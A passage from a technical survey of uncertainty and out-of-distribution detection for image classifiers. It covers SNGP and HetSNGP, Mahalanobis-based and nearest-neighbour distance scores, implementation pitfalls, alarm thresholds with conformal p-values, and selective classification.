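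The order of the two stages matters. With the GP first, most of the uncertainty comes from the noise network near the training data and from the GP far away. When Fortuin and colleagues tried other arrangements, such as adding the two kinds of uncertainty side by side, the two parts competed during training and the noise network tended to account for as much of the uncertainty as possible.

On three concentric rings of points with different amounts of label noise, accuracy was 80.4% for an ordinary network, 84.1% for SNGP, 85.3% for the noise model alone and 86.6% for HetSNGP. On the two crescents, the noise model was confident about the unseen cluster, while SNGP and HetSNGP were not. On ordinary ImageNet photos, HetSNGP was more accurate than SNGP, 76.9% against 75.7%, but its calibration error was higher, 0.033 against 0.014. HetSNGP is worth trying when the labels are known to be noisy.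 For an engineer who mainly wants calibrated confidence, plain SNGP did better in the ImageNet test.

### Implementations and their pitfalls

TensorFlow's model library includes both parts of SNGP as ready-made layers, and its tutorial builds a six-layer version for the two crescents. AWS Fortuna's *Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP)* documents a version for JAX, another machine-learning framework. The code for HetSNGP is in Google's edward2 library, and *probly* (2026), a recent library of uncertainty methods, covers DUQ and Mukhoti and colleagues' density method. The TensorFlow tutorial needs a deprecated option to install its packages and an optimiser that the library labels "legacy".

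The easiest mistake is to count the training data more than once. Both SNGP implementations can add to the precision matrix on every pass, so the program has to reset the matrix at the start of each one. Without a reset, a hundred passes count every photo a hundred times. The variance for photos with a probability of 0.99 in the earlier table would then fall from 0.50 to 0.01. Most of the contributions to the matrix would also come from features computed with earlier weights.

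For ImageNet, Liu and colleagues instead use a moving average, which at each step keeps 99.9% of the old matrix and adds 0.1% of the new batch's contribution. This avoids the reset, but the matrix settles near the contribution of one average batch instead of the sum over all the data, so the variances are on a different scale. The average also shrinks the ridge term to less than 1% of its initial value after 5,000 steps. Liu and colleagues note that the best amplitude depends on which of the two updates is used.

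Default settings differ enough to change the results. AWS Fortuna sets the ridge term to 1, while Liu and colleagues start their moving average at 0.001. Fortuna's documentation warns that too large a value makes the covariance meaningless. Its covariance formula also omits the factor $p(1-p)$, as in regression, so photos the model classifies confidently would get full weight. Fortuna sets the constant $\lambda$ in the corrected softmax to 1 instead of $\pi/8$, which lowers the confidence from 0.69 to 0.62 when the logit gap is 5 and the variance is 100.

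Prediction can run into memory problems because TensorFlow's layer returns the covariance between every pair of inputs in a batch, although the corrected softmax needs only each input's variance. The tutorial classifies 10,000 points at once, so the layer returns 100 million numbers, about 400 megabytes, of which only 10,000 are needed. Predicting in smaller batches avoids this.

The kernel's length scale needs the most care because it determines which distances count as far. Liu and colleagues set it to 2 and found that the results were not very sensitive to it, probably because the network adjusts its features to the kernel during training. If the network can't adjust, a length scale of 2 can make every photo look far from every other. For example, two photos that differ by 1 in each of 512 features are 22.6 apart, and their kernel value is about $10^{-28}$. DUE avoids this problem at the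 start of training by setting the length scale to the average distance between training features.

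## Adding a distance score to a classifier that is already trained

Engineers often can't retrain a classifier, perhaps because training took too much computing or because a supplier delivered only the finished weights. They can still measure distance by running the training photos through the network once, storing a summary of their features, and comparing each new photo's features with that summary. The weights don't change, so the classifier's answers stay the same. The engineers need the training data, or a good sample of it, and have to work with the features the network already produces.

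### Mahalanobis distance

Plain distance from a class's average features is the simplest score, but it works poorly because a class usually varies much more in some directions than in others. Suppose a class is centred at the origin, with a variance of 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both 3 units from the centre, but the first is 1.5 standard deviations out, which is common, and the second is 6 standard deviations out, which almost never happens by chance. The squared *Mahalanobis distance* here divides each squared coordinate by its variance and adds the results, which gives 9/4 = 2.25 for the first point and 9/0.25 = 36 for the second.

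For real features, which also correlate with each other, a covariance matrix replaces the separate variances:

$$M_c(h) = (h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (h_i - \mu_{y_i})(h_i - \mu_{y_i})^\top$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ measures the spread of all $N$ training photos around their own class averages. The warning score is the smallest $M_c(h)$ over all classes. Lee and colleagues proposed this detector in 2018. It assumes that the classes form Gaussian clouds of the same shape, as Müller and Hein (2025) point out in *Mahalanobis++*.

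The 2018 version combined several layers of the network. According to Mukhoti and colleagues, its competitive results also depended on slightly altering the inputs and fine-tuning on held-out OOD examples, which an engineer may not have. Most later work uses only the features just before the output layer, as do the scores below.

### Directions that only add noise

The squared distance adds up one term per direction. For an ordinary photo from a Gaussian class, each term averages 1, so with 512 features the total averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. If foreign photos look ordinary in 511 directions but are centered 6 standard deviations out in the last one, their total averages 548. This shift gives an OOD AUROC of only about 0.78, though it would be obvious with two features.

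Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found this pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested with CIFAR-10 photos as the foreign inputs. The foreign photos stood out in the 120 directions with the largest variance. In the remaining directions they looked like ordinary photos, but those directions still made up much of the total. Their remedy, the *relative Mahalanobis distance*, subtracts a second distance:

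$$R_c(h) = M_c(h) - M_0(h)$$

$M_0$ is the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features regardless of class. In a direction where the classes don't differ, the two Gaussians are almost identical, so their terms cancel.

Replacing the plain distance with the relative one raised the OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 photos from 0.749 to 0.810, slightly above the 0.801 of softmax confidence. On a bacterial DNA task, it raised the AUROC from 0.531 to 0.690. The gain mostly disappeared for large pretrained models after fine-tuning on the task. A fine-tuned vision transformer scored 0.944 with the plain distance and 0.931 with the relative one, perhaps because fine-tuning had already removed most of the irrelevant directions. The DNA task was an exception, where the score still rose from 0.559 with the plain distance to 0.720 with the relative one.

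A more accurate checkpoint can be worse at detecting OOD inputs by distance. Between 50,000 and 500,000 training steps, the DNA network's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, while the OOD AUROC of the plain Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.662 to 0.531. Ren and colleagues found that the AUROC of the relative Mahalanobis distance rose and levelled off along with accuracy.

However, subtracting can make the score miss some distant inputs. If a foreign photo lies 30 standard deviations out in a direction that all classes share, both distances rise by about 900 and the relative score barely changes. This may explain a mixed result in Müller and Hein's tests of a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet. They measured FPR95, the share of foreign inputs that pass as ordinary when the threshold lets 95% of ordinary inputs pass. On NINCO, a set of photos from classes outside ImageNet that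 researchers have checked for stray ImageNet classes, the relative score lowered FPR95 from 69.9% to 58.2%. Averaged over five foreign datasets, some of them much less like ImageNet, it raised FPR95 from 49.5% to 62.5%.

### One covariance matrix or one per class

Mukhoti and colleagues fit a separate Gaussian to each class in their method, DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty), and use the total density at the new input as the signal:

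$$q(h) = \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c)$$

The weight $\pi_c$ is the class's share of the training data, and a low density is the warning sign. The logarithm of one class's term is, up to a constant,

$$\log \pi_c - \tfrac{1}{2} M_c(h) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Sigma_c$$

where $M_c$ now uses the class's own covariance. If all classes had the same covariance and the same share, only $M_c$ would vary, and the density would rank inputs almost exactly as the Mahalanobis distance does. Separate matrices let a compact class have a tight boundary and a varied class a loose one.

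Class-wise covariance matrices also need far more data than a shared one. With 512 features, each matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 photos per class to estimate them from, but CIFAR-100 has only 500. A matrix estimated from 500 photos has zero variance in at least 13 of the 512 directions, so it can't be inverted unless the engineer adds a small constant to its diagonal. Müller and Hein report that attempts to use class-wise densities on already trained ImageNet networks have so far not succeeded. A shared matrix is the safer default when there are many classes.

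DDU fits its Gaussians after training, in one pass through the training data, but it is not strictly an add-on because the network is trained with residual connections and spectral normalisation. With a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the density reached an OOD AUROC of 0.979 on house numbers, compared with 0.944 for softmax entropy and 0.977 for an ensemble of five networks. On ImageNet-O, a set of deliberately difficult photos of things outside the training classes, it reached 0.594 with a 50-layer residual network, compared with 0.507 for softmax entropy. With VGG-16, which has no residual connections, it reached 0.517, barely above chance. Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that residual connections alone may account for part of the success.

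The label should come from the softmax, not the Gaussians. Mukhoti and colleagues show that a mixture fitted to give the best density generally doesn't give the best class probabilities, so DDU uses the softmax probabilities alongside the density.

### Distance to the nearest training examples

A class can have any shape, and a Gaussian may fit it badly. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoid the assumption by storing the training features themselves. They scale every feature vector to length 1 and use the distance to the $k$-th nearest stored vector as the score:

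$$r_k(h) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert, \qquad z = \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Scaling features to length 1 before measuring distance can change which photo looks closer to the training data. Suppose an ordinary photo and its nearest training example both have features of length 30 and point 20 degrees apart. The distance between them is 10.4. A foreign photo has features of length 8 and points 60 degrees away from a training example of length 10. That distance is only 9.2, so the foreign photo looks closer. After scaling, the distances are 0.35 and 1.0, so the ordinary photo is correctly ranked closer. On an ImageNet network, scaling lowered Sun and colleagues' average FPR95 by 61 percentage points.

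The number of neighbours $k$ can be too small or too large. With $k = 1$, one odd or mislabelled training photo can make an unrelated input look close to the training data. If $k$ is larger than the number of photos in a class, the $k$-th neighbour must come from another class, and even ordinary photos look distant. Sun and colleagues tried ten values from 1 to 5,000 on validation data and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Averaging the distances to the nearest $k$ examples worked about as well as using only the $k$-th.

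*Supervised contrastive learning* trains a network to pull photos of the same class together, using a small extra layer at the end. In an ImageNet network trained this way, the 2,048 features before that layer gave better detection on every foreign dataset than the layer's 128 outputs, probably because the small layer discards more information.

Sun and colleagues compared scores on an ordinary 50-layer residual network for ImageNet and found an average FPR95 of 54.7% for nearest neighbours, 67.0% for softmax confidence and 87.4% for the Mahalanobis distance. Müller and Hein used a network of the same design, but the two distances ranked in the opposite order, with 67.8% for nearest neighbours and 49.5% for Mahalanobis. Their network came from a different training run and had an accuracy of 80.9% instead of 75.1%, and some of their foreign datasets were different. A published ranking of scores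 may therefore not hold even for another network with the same architecture.

### Storage and time

The table gives the storage each score needs for a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet, with 2,048 features, 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training photos. Computing a score for a new photo can take about one multiplication per stored number, so the figures also approximate the multiplications per photo. Running the network itself takes about 4 billion multiplications.

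| Score | Numbers to store |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, shared covariance | 6 million |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 10 million |
| Nearest neighbours, 1% of training photos | 26 million |
| Nearest neighbours, all training photos | 2.6 billion |
| Density, one covariance per class | 4.2 billion |

Sun and colleagues found that detection was as good with a random 1% of the training photos as with all of them, with an average FPR95 of 54.3% against 54.7%. The number of neighbours has to be reduced in proportion, from 1,000 to 10. Each photo took 7.0 milliseconds with softmax confidence or with the 1% sample, 10.3 with all the training photos and 35.8 with the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis time probably reflects the implementation, since the distance takes very little arithmetic compared with running the network.

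### Feature length in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts a photo into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Müller and Hein tried to explain why the Mahalanobis distance works very well on some of these networks and badly on others. Using this distance, SwinV2-B, a transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, had an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO, while a vision transformer with 84.5% accuracy had an FPR95 of 31.3%.

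The difference lay in the lengths of the feature vectors. If a class formed a Gaussian cloud in 1,024 dimensions, all its feature vectors would have nearly the same length, because the random deviations in so many directions average out. SwinV2-B's lengths varied far more than this, both within classes and between them. The same happened in some plain vision transformers but not in others, which points to the training recipe as the cause. The 84.5% network was trained with *augreg*, a carefully chosen mix of image alterations and regularisation, and its lengths behaved roughly as a Gaussian predicts. The lengths probably vary in the other networks because the classification loss doesn't require any particular length. Doubling a feature vector doubles each class's weighted sum, so the same class still scores highest, apart from the effect of the fixed offsets.

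Suppose one class has features of length 10 with a standard deviation of 1 across its main direction, and another has length 40 with a standard deviation of 4, so both spread by 10% of their length. The shared variance is the average of 1 and 16, or 8.5. A foreign photo 5 units from the centre of the short class, five of that class's standard deviations, scores 25/8.5 = 2.9. An ordinary photo 8 units from the centre of the long class, two of its standard deviations, scores 64/8.5 = 7.5, so the detector flags it before the foreign photo.

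On SwinV2-B, images whose feature vectors had small norms got low distance scores whether or not they were out-of-distribution. Plain black or single-colour images tend to produce such vectors, so the score often failed to detect them.

*Mahalanobis++* scales every feature vector to length 1 before computing the class averages, the covariance and the distances. In the example, both classes then have a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the scores become roughly 25 for the foreign photo and 4 for the ordinary one. The method has no settings to tune.

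Müller and Hein tested the scaled distance on 44 already trained ImageNet networks with varied architectures, using five out-of-distribution datasets. Compared with the plain distance, it lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9% and did better on 41 of the 44 networks. For SwinV2-B on NINCO, FPR95 fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. They also ran 17 tests with artificial noise images, counting an FPR95 of 10% or more as a failure. SwinV2-B failed 10 of these tests with the plain distance and none with the scaled distance.

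Scaling made detection slightly worse on a 50-layer residual network and on two transformers with augreg training, whose feature lengths were already regular. For the larger of these transformers, FPR95 rose from 21.0% to 23.9%. An engineer can check the lengths of the training features in a few minutes, but scaling is a good default even without the check. Detection still isn't reliable with scaling, since an average FPR95 of 34.9% means that about a third of the foreign photos pass.

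### Refinements from 2025 and 2026

The Mahalanobis score uses only the nearest class. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, also use the distances to the others. An ordinary photo tends to lie near one class average and far from all the rest, so its distances vary a lot. A foreign photo's distances tend to be more alike. Their score subtracts this variation from the smallest distance:

$$S(h) = \min_c M_c(h) - \alpha\, \mathrm{Var}_c\big[M_c(h)\big]$$

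With four classes, one photo might have distances of 4, 10, 10 and 10, which have a variance of 6.75, and another might have distances of 4, 6, 6 and 6, which have a variance of 0.75. Mahalanobis++ would give both photos a score of 4. Subtracting $\alpha = 0.1$ times the variance lowers the scores to 3.3 and 3.9, so the second photo looks more suspicious.

The table shows the average OOD AUROC. The ImageNet column averages results from a residual network and two transformers, and the CIFAR columns show results from an 18-layer residual network.

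| Score | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.808 | 0.787 | 0.899 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.802 | 0.669 | 0.881 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.834 | 0.784 | 0.918 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.878 | 0.828 | 0.908 |
| MahaVar | 0.886 | 0.838 | 0.911 |

Scaling to unit length accounts for most of the improvement, and the variance term adds about 0.01 on the two larger problems. Kim and Yoon tuned $\alpha$ for each ImageNet network on a validation set of foreign photos from the same collection as one of the test sets. Without such photos, an engineer could use their version that replaces $\alpha$ with a ratio, which did about as well on the residual network. The gain also depends on the number of features. A thousand class averages can be equally far apart only in 999 or more dimensions. The smaller transformer, with 768 features, gained 0.003, while the two networks with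 more than 1,000 features gained 0.012 each.

The stored training features can also contain outliers. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that extreme training features lie closer, on average, to some foreign photos than to ordinary ones. Their method clips the stored values but not the new photo's features. For each feature, it measures how far the training values lie from their average and takes a chosen percentile of these distances as the limit. If a feature averages 0.4 and the limit is 0.6, a stored value of 3.2 is clipped to 1.0.

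On a 50-layer residual network for ImageNet, clipping lowered the FPR95 of nearest neighbours by 5.65 percentage points on iNaturalist, a collection of nature photos, without harming detection of texture images. Liu, Wu and colleagues present this as an improvement on near-OOD inputs. But Kim and Yoon classify iNaturalist as far OOD, and in their table it is the easiest foreign dataset for Mahalanobis++. The result is therefore weak evidence that clipping helps with foreign photos that closely resemble known classes.

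The covariance matrix can also be adjusted. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) does this, raising the Mahalanobis distance's average OOD AUROC from 0.688 to 0.798 over four near-OOD tests on an 18-layer residual network. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) question whether full scaling to unit length is always best. Their detector removes only part of the length and uses ordinary data alone to choose how much. Its score measures how sharply a function of the logits curves around the features rather than a distance, but the same choice arises for distance scores.

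### Convolutional networks and transformers

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) compared about twenty scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a pretrained vision transformer fine-tuned for the task. They used four training sets with different numbers of classes, and a separate image model to sort the foreign datasets into near, middle and far. They judged each score by the risk of accepting a wrong answer, averaged over all thresholds. Then they ranked the scores within each test and identified the groups that were statistically tied for best.

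For mistakes on ordinary photos, scores based on softmax probabilities led on both networks, in line with Gogulapati's result on CIFAR-10. For foreign photos, the leaders differed:

| Foreign photos | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Scores from the logits; similarity to nearest training features | Gradient size; reconstruction error |
| Middle and far | Similarity to class averages or nearest training features; distance to the decision boundary | Gradient size; reconstruction error |

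*Gradient size* measures how strongly the network's output would push its weights to change. *Reconstruction error* measures how badly a compressed description of the training features reproduces a new input's features, so it is a distance score in a broad sense. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested the plain Mahalanobis distance but don't single it out as one of the leading scores. They didn't test Mahalanobis++.

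The study's explanation for the difference is how tightly each class's features cluster around their average. In VGG-13 trained on 200 classes, the features were tightly clustered, so similarity to a class average worked well. The transformer kept more structure from its pretraining, and its class averages were less informative. This is plausible, but the two networks differ in design, pretraining and training data, so the results don't show which of these matters. The study also didn't measure computing time.

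### When no distance on the features can help

These scores all use the same features, so feature collapse affects each of them. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Class Subspace* that a severe form of collapse is common when all the training images come from a single domain, such as microscope slides of tissue.

Slides look broadly alike whatever their class, so a feature that separates slides from satellite photos doesn't help predict the labels, and regularisation shrinks it. This leaves mostly the *class subspace*, the few directions that separate the classes. Five directions are enough to separate six classes.

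Their theorem concerns the nearest-neighbour score. Split each feature vector into a part inside the class subspace and a part outside it. Suppose that the squared length of the outside part averages at most $\tau^2$, for familiar and strange inputs alike, and that the inside parts of the two groups differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Then

$$W_1\big(S_{\text{familiar}},\, S_{\text{strange}}\big) \;\le\; \varepsilon + 4\tau^2$$

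$W_1$ is the average amount by which the scores of one group would have to shift to match those of the other. If $\varepsilon$ and $\tau$ are both tiny, the two groups get almost the same scores, so no threshold separates them reliably.

The proof has two steps. First, dropping the outside part changes the distances only slightly, because that part is short. Second, the remaining distances lie inside the class subspace, where the two groups look alike. However, the printed bound seems too strong for ordinary, unsquared distances. If familiar features have no outside part and a strange input has one of length 0.01, its distance can be larger by 0.01, while $4\tau^2$ is only 0.0004. For unsquared distances, the first step supports a bound proportional to $\tau$, which also goes to zero, so the conclusion still holds.

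The Mahalanobis distance can magnify small deviations because it divides by the variance. But a covariance matrix with almost no spread in some directions is hard to invert, so engineers usually add a constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal. The outside part then contributes at most its squared length divided by $\lambda$. For a squared deviation of 0.0001, that is at most 0.01 when $\lambda = 0.01$, which is too small to notice. When $\lambda = 0.000001$, it could be as much as 100, if the deviation is real and not numerical noise. Yang and colleagues don't claim that no scoring rule could recover a faint signal. Recovery is impossible only when training has removed the difference completely, as in the earlier toy map that sets the second coordinate to zero.

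The tests covered eight datasets, including tissue slides, satellite images, food and yoga poses. In six of them, the features of a 50-layer residual network spread over about as many of the 2,048 directions as there were classes. Even so, in 28 of 30 training runs on these six datasets, the features of unfamiliar inputs had a longer component outside the class subspace than those of familiar inputs.

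The table shows averages over all eight datasets. Yang and colleagues define FPR95 the other way round, as the share of familiar images wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the strange ones. The last row uses DINOv2, a general-purpose vision transformer trained on varied images without labels, with no further training.

| Score | Strange images from another domain | New classes from the same domain |
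|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 51.3% | 73.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 35.0% | 70.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| Mahalanobis on DINOv2's features | 1.1% | 81.2% |

The Mahalanobis distance did better than nearest neighbours on images from another domain, as expected if a faint signal remained in the low-variance directions. Switching to features from DINOv2, which had never learned to ignore the difference between a tissue slide and a satellite photo, helped much more. However, DINOv2 was worse than the trained classifier at detecting a new tissue type.

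Fine-tuning can destroy this advantage. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on each dataset, its features spread over fewer and fewer directions, and the Mahalanobis distance's FPR95 on images from another domain was 22.3%. Supervised contrastive learning raised the average FPR95 of nearest neighbours from 35.0% to 44.4% on the eight single-domain datasets, although it had lowered that average from 29.2% to 11.1% in Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests.

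One remedy is to train the classifier to predict the part of DINOv2's features that doesn't separate the classes. This lowered the Mahalanobis distance's FPR95 from 25.6% to 13.9% on other domains and from 70.1% to 59.1% on new classes, but it requires retraining. An engineer with a finished single-domain classifier can instead run a frozen general-purpose model next to it and measure distance in that model's features. This requires running a second network on every photo and mainly helps with inputs from outside the domain.

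## Setting the alarm threshold and combining the two signals

To turn a distance score into an alarm, an engineer has to pick a cut-off. The resulting rule is called a *distance guard*, and it withholds or flags a prediction when the input is farther from the training data than the cut-off. OOD AUROC averages over all possible cut-offs, so an engineer can't tell from a good value how well a particular cut-off will work.

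### A cut-off from held-out data

Engineers usually set the threshold using only ordinary inputs, which is convenient because nobody can collect a fair sample of everything unfamiliar that might turn up. They hold some ordinary inputs out of training, compute their distances, and choose the cut-off that 95% of them fall below. With 1,000 held-out photos, the cut-off lies between the 950th and 951st distances in ascending order.

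The photos used to fit the distances shouldn't also be used to set the cut-off, because their distances are smaller than those of new photos. Take one class with 5,000 training photos and 512 Gaussian features, which is roughly what a density score with one covariance matrix per class has to work with on CIFAR-10. Because the matrix is fitted to those photos, their squared Mahalanobis distances average exactly 512, while new photos from the same class average about 571. A cut-off that passes 95% of the training photos is about 563, so more than half of new photos from the class trigger a false alarm. With one shared matrix for all 50,000 photos, the false-alarm rate is about 7%. The effect is smaller for real features, which vary mostly in fewer than 512 directions. But the network was also trained on the same photos, which pulls their features towards the class averages and makes the effect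 larger.

Mukhoti and colleagues nevertheless set their cut-off at the 99% mark of the training set. In the Gaussian example, that would flag about a third of ordinary photos instead of 1%. Their printed sample code also compares the log density with the cut-off the wrong way round, so anyone who copies it will flag the familiar inputs.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive and 100 of them are OOD. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the guard flags 495 of the 9,900 ordinary inputs. If it also detects 80% of the OOD inputs, only 80 of its 575 alarms are correct, or about 14%.

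A stricter cut-off makes each alarm more likely to be correct but misses more OOD inputs. The table assumes that the scores of ordinary and OOD inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that the 5% row matches the example. The OOD AUROC is then 0.96 in every row.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | OOD inputs caught | OOD inputs missed | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
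| 10% | 990 | 89 | 11 | 8% |
| 5% | 495 | 80 | 20 | 14% |
| 1% | 99 | 56 | 44 | 36% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 27 | 73 | 73% |

The best row depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a missed OOD input does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the 5% row gives the least total harm. If it does 10 times as much harm, the 1% row is best.

Automatic rules for choosing a cut-off often ignore all this. In *A unified uncertainty-informed approach for risk management of deep learning models*, Xue, Chung and colleagues (2026) set two cut-offs on the variance of an SNGP model that predicts diabetes. Below 0.010 a user may trust the prediction, between 0.010 and 0.034 a person should examine it, and above 0.034 the case counts as outside the model's scope. The lower cut-off maximises *Youden's index*, which here is the share of mistakes caught minus the share of correct predictions flagged. They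 write that this minimises classification error, which is true only if mistakes and correct predictions are equally common. In the OOD example above, maximising the index would give a false-alarm rate of about 11%, because the 100 OOD inputs count as much in total as the 9,900 ordinary ones.

Xue and colleagues set the upper cut-off at the largest variance in the validation data, so it depends on a single case, and more validation data can only raise it. It also seems too strict for some patients. They trained the model on non-Hispanic white people and tested it on everyone else, adding noise to exaggerate the difference. Accuracy fell only from 87% to 83%, but the average variance was 0.041, already outside the model's supposed scope.

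### Guaranteeing the false-alarm rate

*Conformal p-values* turn the held-out rule into one with a mathematical guarantee. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study them for outlier detection. For a score that rises with distance, the p-value of a new input $x$ is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the new input's distance and $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the distances of $n$ held-out ordinary inputs. If 9 of 999 held-out photos are at least as far out as the new one, its p-value $p(x)$ is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.01. The guard flags an input when $p(x)$ is at most a chosen level $\alpha$. An ordinary photo is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$. This bound holds for any network and any score, provided that new ordinary inputs come from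 the same source as the held-out ones.

The guarantee applies only to ordinary inputs and does not ensure any detection rate on OOD inputs. For example, a score that assigns each photo a random number satisfies the guarantee, but at $\alpha = 0.05$ it flags 5% of the cats and 5% of the aeroplanes. A network that maps aeroplanes onto the features of cats detects them no better than this random score.

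The guarantee is also an average over many possible held-out sets, while an engineer has just one. Bates and colleagues use the known result that the false-alarm rate for a particular set follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the actual rate typically differs from 5% by about 2.2 percentage points with 99 held-out photos and by 0.7 with 999. Low rates need more data, since even with 1,600 held-out points, a nominal rate of 1% can turn out to be above 1.5%.

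Bates and colleagues also construct larger p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of held-out sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 held-out points, an ordinary p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038, so the guard detects fewer inputs far from the training data.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* directly controls the expected share of alarms that are false. It sorts the p-values of $m$ new inputs, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the inputs with the $k$ smallest p-values. The p-values are dependent because they are all computed from the same held-out set, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates. For example, if the held-out photos lie unusually close to the class averages, all the new p-values will be too small. Bates and colleagues proved that, despite this dependence, the procedure keeps the expected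 share of alarms that are false at or below $\alpha$, again on average over held-out sets.

In the example with 10,000 inputs, a target of 20% would catch only about 22 of the 100 OOD inputs. The procedure would also need many held-out photos, because flagging a single input requires a p-value of 0.00002 or less, which is impossible with fewer than 49,999 photos. Flagging 50 inputs together requires p-values of 0.001 or less, which are possible with 999 photos.

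### One cut-off per class

A single cut-off treats all classes alike, although some vary much more than others. Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe this problem for microscope slides of mouse liver in *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*. Their network labels each pixel as healthy tissue or one of several known kinds of damage, and a Mahalanobis distance on unit-length features flags tissue that fits none of them. Known damage tends to lie further from its class average than healthy tissue does, so a cut-off that suits the pooled pixels rejects much of the known damage as unfamiliar.

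Graf and colleagues group pixels by predicted class and set a separate cut-off for each group. For the test, they left two categories out of training, dying cells and artefacts of staining or processing.

| Outcome | One cut-off | One per class |
|---|---|---|
| Known damage flagged as unknown | 28.08% | 3.64% |
| Unknown findings labelled as known damage | 0.69% | 10.51% |
| Unknown findings labelled as healthy | 0.30% | 0.11% |
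| Healthy tissue labelled as abnormal | 0.32% | 0.35% |

The per-class version confuses more unknown findings with known damage, but it almost never calls them healthy, which is the mistake that matters most in drug testing. Graf and colleagues prefer it because known damage is more common. However, the comparison changes two things at once, because they tuned the share of pixels to accept separately for each version, choosing 98.6% for the single cut-off and 99.6% for the class cut-offs. Some of the drop from 28% to 4% may come from the looser setting. They also set the cut-offs on training and validation data together.

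An engineer can compute a conformal p-value for each class by comparing a new input only with held-out inputs that received the same label, but this is difficult for rare classes. With 50 such held-out inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, about 2%, so a guard with a 1% threshold would never flag anything in that class.

### Distance first, then entropy

Mukhoti and colleagues apply their two signals, feature density and softmax entropy, in a fixed order:

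1. If the feature density is low, flag the input as OOD and ignore the softmax probabilities.
2. If the density is high and the softmax entropy is also high, report a familiar but ambiguous input.
3. If the density is high and the entropy is low, accept the predicted label.

If a classifier is trained on photos of cats and dogs, the distance check should flag an aeroplane, and the entropy check should flag a badly lit photo that could show either animal. The distance check comes first because entropy is only meaningful for familiar inputs.

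The table gives the results of their experiment with ambiguous digits, measured as the OOD AUROC for telling pictures of clothing from digits. They made the ambiguous digits by blending the internal codes of two digits in a generative model, and these images made up half of the training set.

| Network | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
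| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 0.830 | 0.999 |

The results for the two older networks show that the first step of the rule works only as well as the features it uses. The data also favour the rule because half the inputs are ambiguous, which is rare in real collections. On data with fewer ambiguous inputs, entropy alone falls less far behind the rule.

Keeping the two signals separate also helps in choosing new images to label. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this on a pool of 1,000 clear and 60,000 ambiguous digits. A network trained on the images with the lowest density reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels. A network trained on images chosen by softmax entropy never exceeded about 50%, presumably because this method kept selecting ambiguous digits.

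If the distance and entropy alarms each flag 5% of ordinary inputs, together they can flag up to 10%. Someone who can review only 5% might therefore allow 1% for distance and 4% for entropy.

### Abstaining from likely mistakes

For many systems, whether the answer is wrong matters more than the reason for an alarm. In *selective classification*, a classifier can abstain, and it is judged by its *coverage*, the share of inputs it answers, and its *selective risk*, the error rate among those answers. If Gogulapati's network abstained on 1,000 of the 10,000 test photos and so avoided 500 of its 708 mistakes, its coverage would be 90% and its selective risk 208/9,000, or 2.3%.

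Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, derive the ideal score from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. Among all rules that reject a given share of the correct answers, the one that lets through the fewest wrong answers sets a threshold on the likelihood ratio

$$s(x) = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}$$

where $p_c$ is the density of inputs that the classifier gets right and $p_w$ the density of those it gets wrong. Nobody knows these densities, so Heng and Soh estimate the ratio from distances. They split the training features into correctly and wrongly classified ones and measure the distance to each group. In the nearest-neighbour version, an input at distance 0.2 from the correct group and 0.8 from the wrong one scores $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39. The Mahalanobis version subtracts one squared distance from the other.

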